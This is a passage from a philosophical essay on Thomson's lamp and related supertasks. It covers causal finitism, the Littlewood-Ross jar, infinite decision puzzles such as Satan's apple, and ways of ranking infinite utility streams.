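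One could instead read ½ as the chance that the lamp is on. This reading makes sense, but the lamp would still be either on or off, and the timetable doesn't determine the chance. The chance that the lamp ends up on is 1 in the first bouncing-ball circuit and 0 in the second.

### Is the final state a result of the presses?

Even if the lamp can be on at the end without contradiction, the presses may not have turned it on. *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks* names this gap after Benacerraf. Szabó's defence of Black gives a general argument that the final state could not result from the presses.

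Szabó begins with a six-year-old who counts the guests at his birthday party. He counts those in each room, writes the number down and starts again from 1 in the next room. Before he adds up the numbers, he has counted each guest but has not yet counted the guests, because his counting has not led to an answer to "How many are there?" Szabó thinks that someone who called out every prime number on Russell's timetable would never get beyond this stage. The caller might come to believe that there are infinitely many primes, but not as a result of calling them out.

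Szabó uses the word "ultra-task" for a single task that someone does by performing a supertask, such as counting the primes by calling out each one. In Szabó's view, supertasks are possible but ultra-tasks are not, unless the laws of nature are very odd. For example, Hercules could cut off infinitely many of the Hydra's heads, and the Hydra could then be dead, but he would not have killed it.

The argument relies on the condition that a process brings about a state only if, given the process, the state is more likely to hold than not. Beta and Gamma, the two machines that pass a single marble back and forth, work symmetrically, so the marble is no more likely to end up on one side than on the other. Wherever it ends up, neither machine has brought that about. Alpha, which moves infinitely many marbles once each, makes the same movements as Beta. Szabó holds that ordinary laws would not distinguish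 between them, so Alpha has not brought about its outcome either.

This is convincing for the lamp as Thomson described it. Nothing about the presses makes "on" more likely than "off", so if the lamp is on, either something else explains why or nothing does. It is less convincing for supertasks in general. Szabó grants that the continuity of motion is a fairly natural law, and that under it Beta's marble would have to vanish, while the marbles in the hybrid machine could all end up on the right. But then an ordinary law distinguishes between the machines. If each of Alpha's marbles stays where Alpha put it, they are certain to be on the right at the end, so Alpha meets the condition that Beta fails. Szabó can correctly reply that meeting the condition doesn't show that Alpha moved the marbles, but the case against Alpha then rests on the intuition that the two machines are alike, which is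 the doubtful step in Black's original argument.

The bouncing ball is also hard to fit into Szabó's view. With k = ½, each bounce removes three quarters of the ball's remaining energy, and at two minutes the ball has none. It would be odd to deny that the bounces brought it to rest, even though no single bounce did.

### Causal finitism

The philosopher Alexander Pruss draws a more drastic conclusion from puzzles like this. He defends causal finitism, the view that nothing can have infinitely many causes. If he is right, Thomson's lamp is impossible, because its final state would have infinitely many presses among its causes.

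Pruss agrees that Thomson's original story is only a puzzle, since neither answer is absurd. In a blog post, he turned it into a paradox by adding the premise that if none of a number of interactions changes a system, removing all of them won't affect it. He takes this to hold even for infinitely many interactions.

We can group the presses into pairs: first and second, third and fourth, and so on. Each pair leaves the lamp as it was, so by the premise we can remove them all without affecting the final state. No presses are left, so the lamp is off. But we can also pair the second press with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on. Removing all these pairs leaves only the first press, so the lamp would have to be on as well as off.

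Schmid (2021), in *A Step-by-Step Argument for Causal Finitism*, gives a version of the argument that adds pairs of presses instead of removing them. He accepts that the timetable alone doesn't determine the final state, and relies on further principles to settle it. He defends these principles by asking what could explain a change in the lamp if none of the added pairs made a difference to it.

An objection that Schmid considers is that the two pairings are just two ways of bracketing Thomson's series:

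(1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + ... = 0

1 + (−1 + 1) + (−1 + 1) + ... = 1

Mathematicians conclude from this that we can't freely bracket a series that has no sum, not that infinite series are impossible. Pruss's premise is easy to justify for any finite number of pairs, since we can remove them one at a time. Extending it to infinitely many pairs assumes that what holds for each finite number also holds for infinitely many, which is the mistake Thomson illustrated with the chocolate.

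The first bouncing-ball circuit seems to be a counterexample to Schmid's principles. The lamp is dark before the ball touches the plate and dark again after it leaves, yet after infinitely many touches the lamp is on. Schmid could answer that the bounces do change something, because they lower the ball. But then his principles apply only to interactions that leave the whole mechanism unchanged, and the paradox would not arise for a lamp whose switch moves less each time.

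Pruss himself found another counterexample. Suppose he takes a piece of paper out of a cool oven, his son bakes a pie in the oven, and Pruss puts the paper back the next day, once the oven has cooled. Removing and returning the paper leaves the oven as it was, but the paper would have burned if he had left it there. He thought he could avoid the problem by requiring that the interactions not overlap in time. Still, he was "worried about this whole approach" because he found it so hard to define an interaction that does nothing.

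Schmid acknowledges that his argument doesn't force anyone to accept causal finitism. It shows that his principles conflict with the possibility of infinite causal histories, given that such histories would make a lamp like Thomson's possible, and readers can decide which to give up. He prefers to give up infinite causal histories because this deals with many paradoxes at once. Denying that time is infinitely divisible, by contrast, would rule out Thomson's timetable but not every version of the lamp. If a timeline with infinitely many days were followed by a copy of itself, someone could press the button once on every day of the first timeline, and we could ask what state the lamp is in on the first day of the second. Causal finitism rules out this version too.

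In later work on a related family of paradoxes, Schmid favours a solution that assumes less. *Benardete Paradoxes, Causal Finitism, and the Unsatisfiable Pair Diagnosis*, by Schmid and Malpass, discusses a man called Fred and infinitely many Reapers. The first Reaper is due to kill him at 60 seconds past ten, the second at 30 seconds past, the third at 15, and so on, but each acts only if no earlier one has. Fred can't survive, since the first Reaper would kill him if nobody else had. But no Reaper can kill him, because another was due to kill him earlier. Schmid and Malpass argue that the story is impossible simply because its conditions contradict each other, and that we don't need a theory of causation to explain this.

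They also argue that causal finitism commits its defenders to controversial claims. The position of a falling object seems to depend on its position at every earlier moment of the fall. If time is continuous, that position has infinitely many causes, which causal finitism rules out. Pruss denies that causal finitism strictly implies that time comes in smallest units, but Schmid and Malpass reply that avoiding this conclusion requires other controversial claims about physics.

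Their approach also suits the reworked lamp. Pruss's premise and Thomson's timetable can't both hold, and restricting the premise to finitely many interactions gives up less than rejecting every infinite causal history. Causal finitism may rule out even Zeno's run, because the runner's arrival seems to depend on his having been at each half-way point. Its defenders can reply that these are not separate causes, because he makes only one continuous run. Thomson gave the same explanation for why the runner can finish.

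## What does the lamp teach about infinite decisions and infinite value?

### A jar that ends up empty

The presses of the lamp's button don't determine whether it ends up on or off. In some other supertasks the steps do determine the final state, but it is nothing like what they seemed to be leading to. John Littlewood published the best-known example in 1953, and Sheldon Ross later expanded on it in a probability textbook. Someone has an enormous jar and infinitely many balls, numbered 1, 2, 3, and so on. At stage 1 they put in balls 1 to 10 and take out ball 1. At stage 2 they put in balls 11 to 20 and take out ball 2. They continue this way, faster and faster, and complete every stage in a finite time. The jar holds 9 balls after stage 1, 18 after stage 2, and 9n after stage n.

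Littlewood and Ross both answered that the jar is empty at the end. Each ball n came out at stage n, so no ball could still be inside. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Allis and Koetsier (1991) defended this answer with the principle that balls move continuously, so they cannot jump back into the jar at the last moment.

Each ball moves only twice, once in and once out. So unlike the lamp, each ball has a last change, and a version of the persistence rule determines where the ball is at the end.

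The number of balls in the jar grows without limit and then drops to 0. John Earman and Norton point out that we can keep either the balls' paths or their count continuous, but not both. It is better to keep the paths continuous, because the count depends only on where the balls are. The earlier counts don't even determine the final one. If the person takes out ball 10n instead of ball n at stage n, the jar again holds 9, 18, 27, ... balls, but infinitely many remain at the end, because balls 1 to 9, 11 to 19, and so on never leave.

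Some philosophers reject the conclusion that the jar ends up empty. Van Bendegem, whom Gwiazda quotes, considered the jar an impossible supertask "much like the Thomson Lamp supertask". But the story leads to a contradiction only if we add the assumption that the final count must equal the limit of the earlier counts, which nothing in the story requires.

### Profitable choices that leave nothing

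Barrett and Arntzenius, in *An Infinite Decision Puzzle* (1999), made a game out of the same idea. A player starts with no money, beside an infinite stack of dollar bills with serial numbers 1, 2, 3, and so on. At offer n the player can do one of two things:

- take $1 from the top of the stack;
- take $2^(n+1) from the top, then give back the lowest-numbered bill in hand, which the bank destroys.

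The offers come at ½ minute, ¾, ⅞, and so on. A player who always takes the larger sum gets 4 bills at the first offer and returns bill 1, leaving $3. At the second offer the player gets 8 more and returns bill 2, for a total of $10, and at the third gets 16 more and returns bill 3, for a total of $25. After n offers this player has 2^(n+2) − n − 4 dollars, while someone who always takes the single dollar has only n. But the first player returns bill n at offer n, so by one minute every bill has been returned and this player has nothing, while the other has infinitely many dollars.

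No single choice causes the loss. Someone who takes the larger sum a million times, and single dollars ever after, still ends up with infinitely many bills. But taking the larger sum infinitely often means losing everything, even with single dollars in between, because any given bill has only finitely many below it and will eventually go back. Barrett and Arntzenius concluded that it isn't always rational to choose the most profitable option in each transaction. Pulier and Machina each tried to dissolve the puzzle in 2000. Barrett and Arntzenius replied in *Why the Infinite Decision Puzzle is Puzzling* (2002) that both had misunderstood how it works.

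Gwiazda recommends the larger sum. He thinks nobody can complete a supertask, so the player never reaches a moment after all the offers when he is broke. Gwiazda compares the players using Robinson's hyperreals, a number system in which an infinite sequence can represent an infinite number. The sequence 3, 10, 25, ... represents a larger infinite number than 1, 2, 3, ... does.

This works well when one player stays ahead. But Gwiazda also considers a player whose money goes 2, 4, 6, 8, ... and another whose money goes 3, 3, 7, 7, ..., so that the lead changes at every offer. To say who has more, we first have to choose which positions in the sequences count, using a mathematical device called an ultrafilter. Gwiazda is happy to let this arbitrary choice decide, but the choice seems no better founded than a stipulated limit rule for the lamp.

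A supertask can also turn losses into gains. In another example from Earman and Norton, someone sells two shares in a business for $1,000 each. Each buyer splits the share and sells the halves for $1,000 each to two more people, who do the same. At every stage, the debts of the latest buyers equal everyone else's profits. If there are finitely many people, the last buyers are left in debt, but if there are infinitely many, every buyer finds two more and everyone makes a profit.

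### Satan's apple

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, blame the losses in games like Barrett and Arntzenius's on a failure to look ahead. A player who will take the larger sum infinitely often later gains nothing by taking it now, because the bills gained now will go back too. They also describe a puzzle in which the chooser looks ahead and still does badly.

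In one puzzle, Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat whatever she takes, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, she must leave the Garden of Eden. In Meacham's version (2010, *Binding and Its Consequences*), the pieces are ½, ¼, ⅛, ... of the apple, each is worth its size to Eve, and she loses 10 units if she is expelled. Satan offers her the pieces one at a time, on the lamp's timetable.

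Eve considers piece 1. If she takes only finitely many of the others, she can take it without penalty. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she will have to leave whether or not she takes it. Either way, taking it makes her ½ better off. The same reasoning applies to every piece, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9 units, when she could have had 0 by refusing everything.

Arntzenius and colleagues first suppose that Eve chooses all her pieces at once, and they think Satan's reasoning fails in that case. With finitely many options, one must be best, and if taking piece 1 always improves a selection, the best selection includes it. But Eve has no best selection. She can improve on any finite selection by adding a piece, and infinite selections are disastrous. So although each piece is worth adding, it doesn't follow that she should take every piece. She should pick some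 large finite number, though no number is the right one.

When Eve chooses one piece at a time, the answer depends on whether she can bind herself irrevocably to a plan. If she can, she might bind herself to taking the first million pieces and no more. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that if she can't, and is sure that taking a piece won't affect her later choices, rationality requires her to take every piece. Merely resolving to stop at a million won't help, because she will have the same reason to take the next piece as she had to take the earlier ones.

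They make this easier to accept by replacing Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece. Adviser 37 can't influence the others, so should recommend taking piece 37. All the advisers do their jobs properly, yet Eve loses her home. On this view, she suffers because she can't bind herself, not because she is irrational.

Eve's binding would also have to be perfect. A footnote in the paper credits Jamie Dreier with the observation that if she has even a tiny independent chance of weakening at each later piece, such as one in ten million, she is certain to weaken infinitely often.

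Meacham rejects the principle behind this defence, which he calls the Binding Principle: a bad result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for people who cannot bind themselves. He objects that an Eve who can bind herself has extra options and so faces a different problem. A theory's success there doesn't excuse a bad result in the original problem. Meacham also constructs a theory that doesn't lead the unbound Eve to disaster, so the defence can't rest on the claim that every theory does. This "cohesive" decision theory tells people to act as they would have wanted to bind themselves to act at the outset. It allows Eve to stop after, say, 100 pieces, having eaten almost the whole apple and kept her place in the Garden.

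His theory has problems of its own. An alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of the local bar would ideally go there and not drink. Cohesive theory therefore recommends going, even if she expects to drink once she arrives. Arntzenius and colleagues could also ask why Eve should refuse piece 101, when taking it would make her better off. Meacham thinks this question assumes the standard theory he is challenging. Their underlying disagreement is about whether we should judge Eve's choices singly or as parts of a plan. Arntzenius and colleagues judge them singly because people only face particular decisions at particular times. Meacham has shown that judging choices singly is a commitment of their theory, and that a theory without it can save Eve from expulsion.

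### When the outcome differs from the limit

Taking the first n pieces is worth 1 − 1/2^n to Eve. As n grows, this value approaches 1, and the plan matches "take every piece" on more and more pieces. Yet taking every piece is worth −9. This is a discontinuity at infinity, meaning that the outcome of the whole infinite sequence differs from the limit of the outcomes of its finite stages. The jar has one too, but strictly speaking the lamp does not, because its states have no limit.

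A discontinuity like this makes Eve vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that each look worthwhile but together leave the trader poorer. Money pumps usually catch people with circular preferences, but Eve's preferences aren't circular. Suppose she starts out committed to taking every piece. She would pay a small fee to switch to taking only piece 1, another to add piece 2, another to add piece 3, and so on, with each fee smaller than the value of the piece. After infinitely many trades she is again committed to taking every piece, but has paid all the fees. So either something is wrong with her apparently sensible preferences, or falling for a money pump doesn't prove that someone is irrational.

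Vann McGee used a related series of bets to argue that a rational person must set an upper limit on how much anything can be worth. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Trust in Bayes* (2008) describes a version in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. Bet 1 loses $1 if the first tails comes on toss 1 and wins $3 if it comes on toss 2. Bet 2 loses $4 on toss 2 and wins $9 on toss 3. Bet 3 loses $10 on toss 3 and wins $21 on toss 4, and so on. The bets have expected values of $¼, $⅛, $1/16, ..., so each is worth taking, and together these add up to $½. But anyone who takes them all loses $1 no matter when the first tails comes. After any finite number of bets, the bettor still wins if the first tails comes on one particular toss. The next bet turns that win into a $1 loss and adds a larger win on the following toss, so when all the bets are taken, no winning toss is left.

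Yudkowsky replied that the whole set of bets is worth −$1, which isn't the limit of what the finite sets are worth. So a rational person's choice about the whole set needn't be the limit of their choices about finite sets. They can accept any finite number of the bets and still refuse the whole set. A commenter objected that McGee's upper limit was meant to guarantee that choosing by expected value gives good results, and that Yudkowsky was giving up this guarantee. Yudkowsky answered that a limit on value doesn't remove the difficulty. Someone who could never value anything at more than $1 might still swap $0.50 today for $0.75 tomorrow, then for $0.875 the day after, and never collect.

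His answer shows that McGee's remedy is incomplete, but it doesn't provide a way to value an infinite package. He also notes that the odd-numbered bets seem to be worth $⅓ together and the even-numbered ones $⅙, although all the bets together lose $1. The $⅓ figure depends on adding the odd-numbered bets one at a time. If we add toss by toss instead, the running totals are −½, ¼, −1, 5/16, ..., which don't converge.

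### Two alternating futures

The same trouble arises when we compare futures that contain infinitely many people. Economists describe such a future as a stream of numbers, one for the well-being of each generation. Here are two streams:

odd stream: 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...

even stream: 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...

In the odd stream the odd-numbered generations do well, and in the even stream the even-numbered ones do. Both totals are infinite, so comparing them doesn't help. We can instead track how far the odd stream is ahead after each generation. Its lead is 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., which is the sequence of the lamp's states.

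Asheim, d'Aspremont and Banerjee (2008) discuss this pair in *Generalized time-invariant overtaking*. Under the catching-up rule, one stream is at least as good as another if, from some generation on, its running total is never smaller than the other's. The even stream's total repeatedly falls below the odd stream's and never exceeds it, so the odd stream is better.

Asheim and colleagues call this rule "traditional overtaking", but others use a stricter one, under which a stream is better only if it eventually gets ahead and stays ahead. Wilkinson, in *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe*, states such a rule for ever larger regions of space and time, and counts two worlds as equal only if the running difference eventually stays at 0. The difference between our streams keeps returning to both 0 and 1, so neither is better, but they aren't equal. Hyperreals give the same result.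 According to *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), one stream beats another by overtaking exactly when its hyperreal sum is higher on every ultrafilter. The odd stream is ahead by 1 on an ultrafilter that favours odd positions, but level on one that favours even positions.

*The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (Nakamura 2025) studies rules that rank streams by their long-run averages. The odd stream's average is ½, the Cesàro mean of the lamp's states. The even stream's running averages, 0, ½, ⅓, ½, ..., also approach ½, so the streams rank equally under these rules. They are also equal under any rule that lets us swap neighbouring generations throughout a stream, since swapping generations 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on turns one stream into the other.

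A further rule comes from discounting, which means giving later generations less weight. If each generation counts for δ times as much as the one before, where δ is a little below 1, the odd stream is ahead by

1 − δ + δ² − δ³ + ... = 1/(1 + δ).

Jonsson and Voorneveld (2018), in *The limit of discounted utilitarianism*, base a rule on what happens as δ approaches 1 and the discounting fades away. The odd stream's lead then approaches ½. Thomson rejected this number because no lamp is half-on, but it makes sense here, since one future can be half a unit better than another. Nakamura, however, multiplies the discounted total by 1 − δ to turn it into an average, and the lead then shrinks to 0.

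### What each verdict costs

If we call the streams equal because we can swap neighbours, adding the same first generation to both can make one better than the other. If we add a generation with a well-being of 0 to the front of each, the odd stream becomes 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., which is the original even stream and, by the swapping rule, as good as 1, 0, 1, 0, .... The even stream becomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., which is the same as 1, 0, 1, 0, ... except that the first generation is worse off. If making one generation worse off and none better off makes a future worse, the lengthened even stream is worse than the lengthened odd stream.

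The catching-up rule avoids this, but its ranking depends on the order of the generations, even when each generation's well-being stays the same. If we swap neighbours in both streams, the odd stream becomes the even one and vice versa, so the ranking flips. Asheim and colleagues also give a rearrangement that turns the odd stream into 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ... and the even stream into 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, .... The even stream's lead is then 1, 2, 1, 2, ..., so it wins even under the strict overtaking rule.

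Averaging has a different problem. Raising the well-being of one generation, or of a million, doesn't change the long-run average. Nakamura accepts this, and only requires a future to rank higher when every generation gains by at least some fixed amount. Some streams also have no long-run average. If one good generation is followed by two bad ones, four good ones, eight bad ones, and so on, the running average keeps swinging between about ⅓ and ⅔.

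Asheim and colleagues propose a rule that ignores order. One stream is at least as good as another if its total is at least as high for some finite group of generations, and remains so whichever finite set of other generations we add. Neither of our streams passes this test, since we can add odd-numbered generations to favour one or even-numbered generations to favour the other. Asheim and colleagues regard it as a merit that the rule leaves such streams unranked. The rule still ranks 1, ½, ½, ½, ... above 0, ¾, ⅝, 9/16, ..., because the differences are 1, −¼, −⅛, −1/16, ..., which add up to ½ in any order.

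Wilkinson argues that in an infinite universe, rules that ignore order can't compare the outcomes people actually have to choose between, so we need rules that depend on where and when things happen. But under relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which of two distant events came first. Existing rules that depend on time can therefore rank worlds differently for different observers, even though which world is better shouldn't depend on how fast anyone is moving. Wilkinson thinks he can repair the rules with tools from physics. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) takes the other approach, in which rearranging the population makes no difference.

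When chance is involved, it also matters whether we compare plans person by person or outcome by outcome. Hong and Russell (2024), in *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, imagine a hotel with infinitely many guests and a coin tossed until it lands heads. In the risky plan, if the first heads comes on toss k, every guest gets 2^k units of happiness. In the safe plan, the guest in room n gets 2^n units for certain. Each guest's expected happiness is infinite in the risky plan and finite in the safe one, so the risky plan seems better for everyone. But suppose the first heads comes on toss 3. The risky plan gives everyone 8 units. The safe plan gives less than that to only two guests, and gives infinitely many guests at least 8 units more. Whenever the first heads comes, the safe plan gives less to only finitely many guests and more to infinitely many, so it is sure to turn out better. Hong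 and Russell prove that a similar conflict arises from much weaker assumptions about risk and about how to weigh one person's good against another's.

### A ranking has no two-minute mark

The economists' problem grew out of a debate about the well-being of future generations, not out of Thomson's problem. Frank Ramsey objected to discounting future well-being in 1928, and Atsumi and von Weizsäcker published their overtaking criteria in 1965 as part of that debate. The shared structure of the lamp and the alternating streams isn't evidence that one influenced the other.

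They also differ in what could answer the question. A lamp that still exists at two minutes is on or off, and we could find out which by looking at it or learning how its switch works. No such investigation would settle which stream is better. Even if all the generations lived and died within two minutes, an observer at the end would learn only how well each had lived, which we already know. We lack a principle for comparing the streams, and we can judge a principle only by how plausible it is and what else follows from it.

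A lamp must be either on or off, but two futures can be neither equally good nor one better than the other. Any ranking that we can explicitly describe must leave some pairs of futures unranked if it treats generations equally and counts every improvement. Asheim and colleagues credit Lauwers and Zame with confirming this in 2007.
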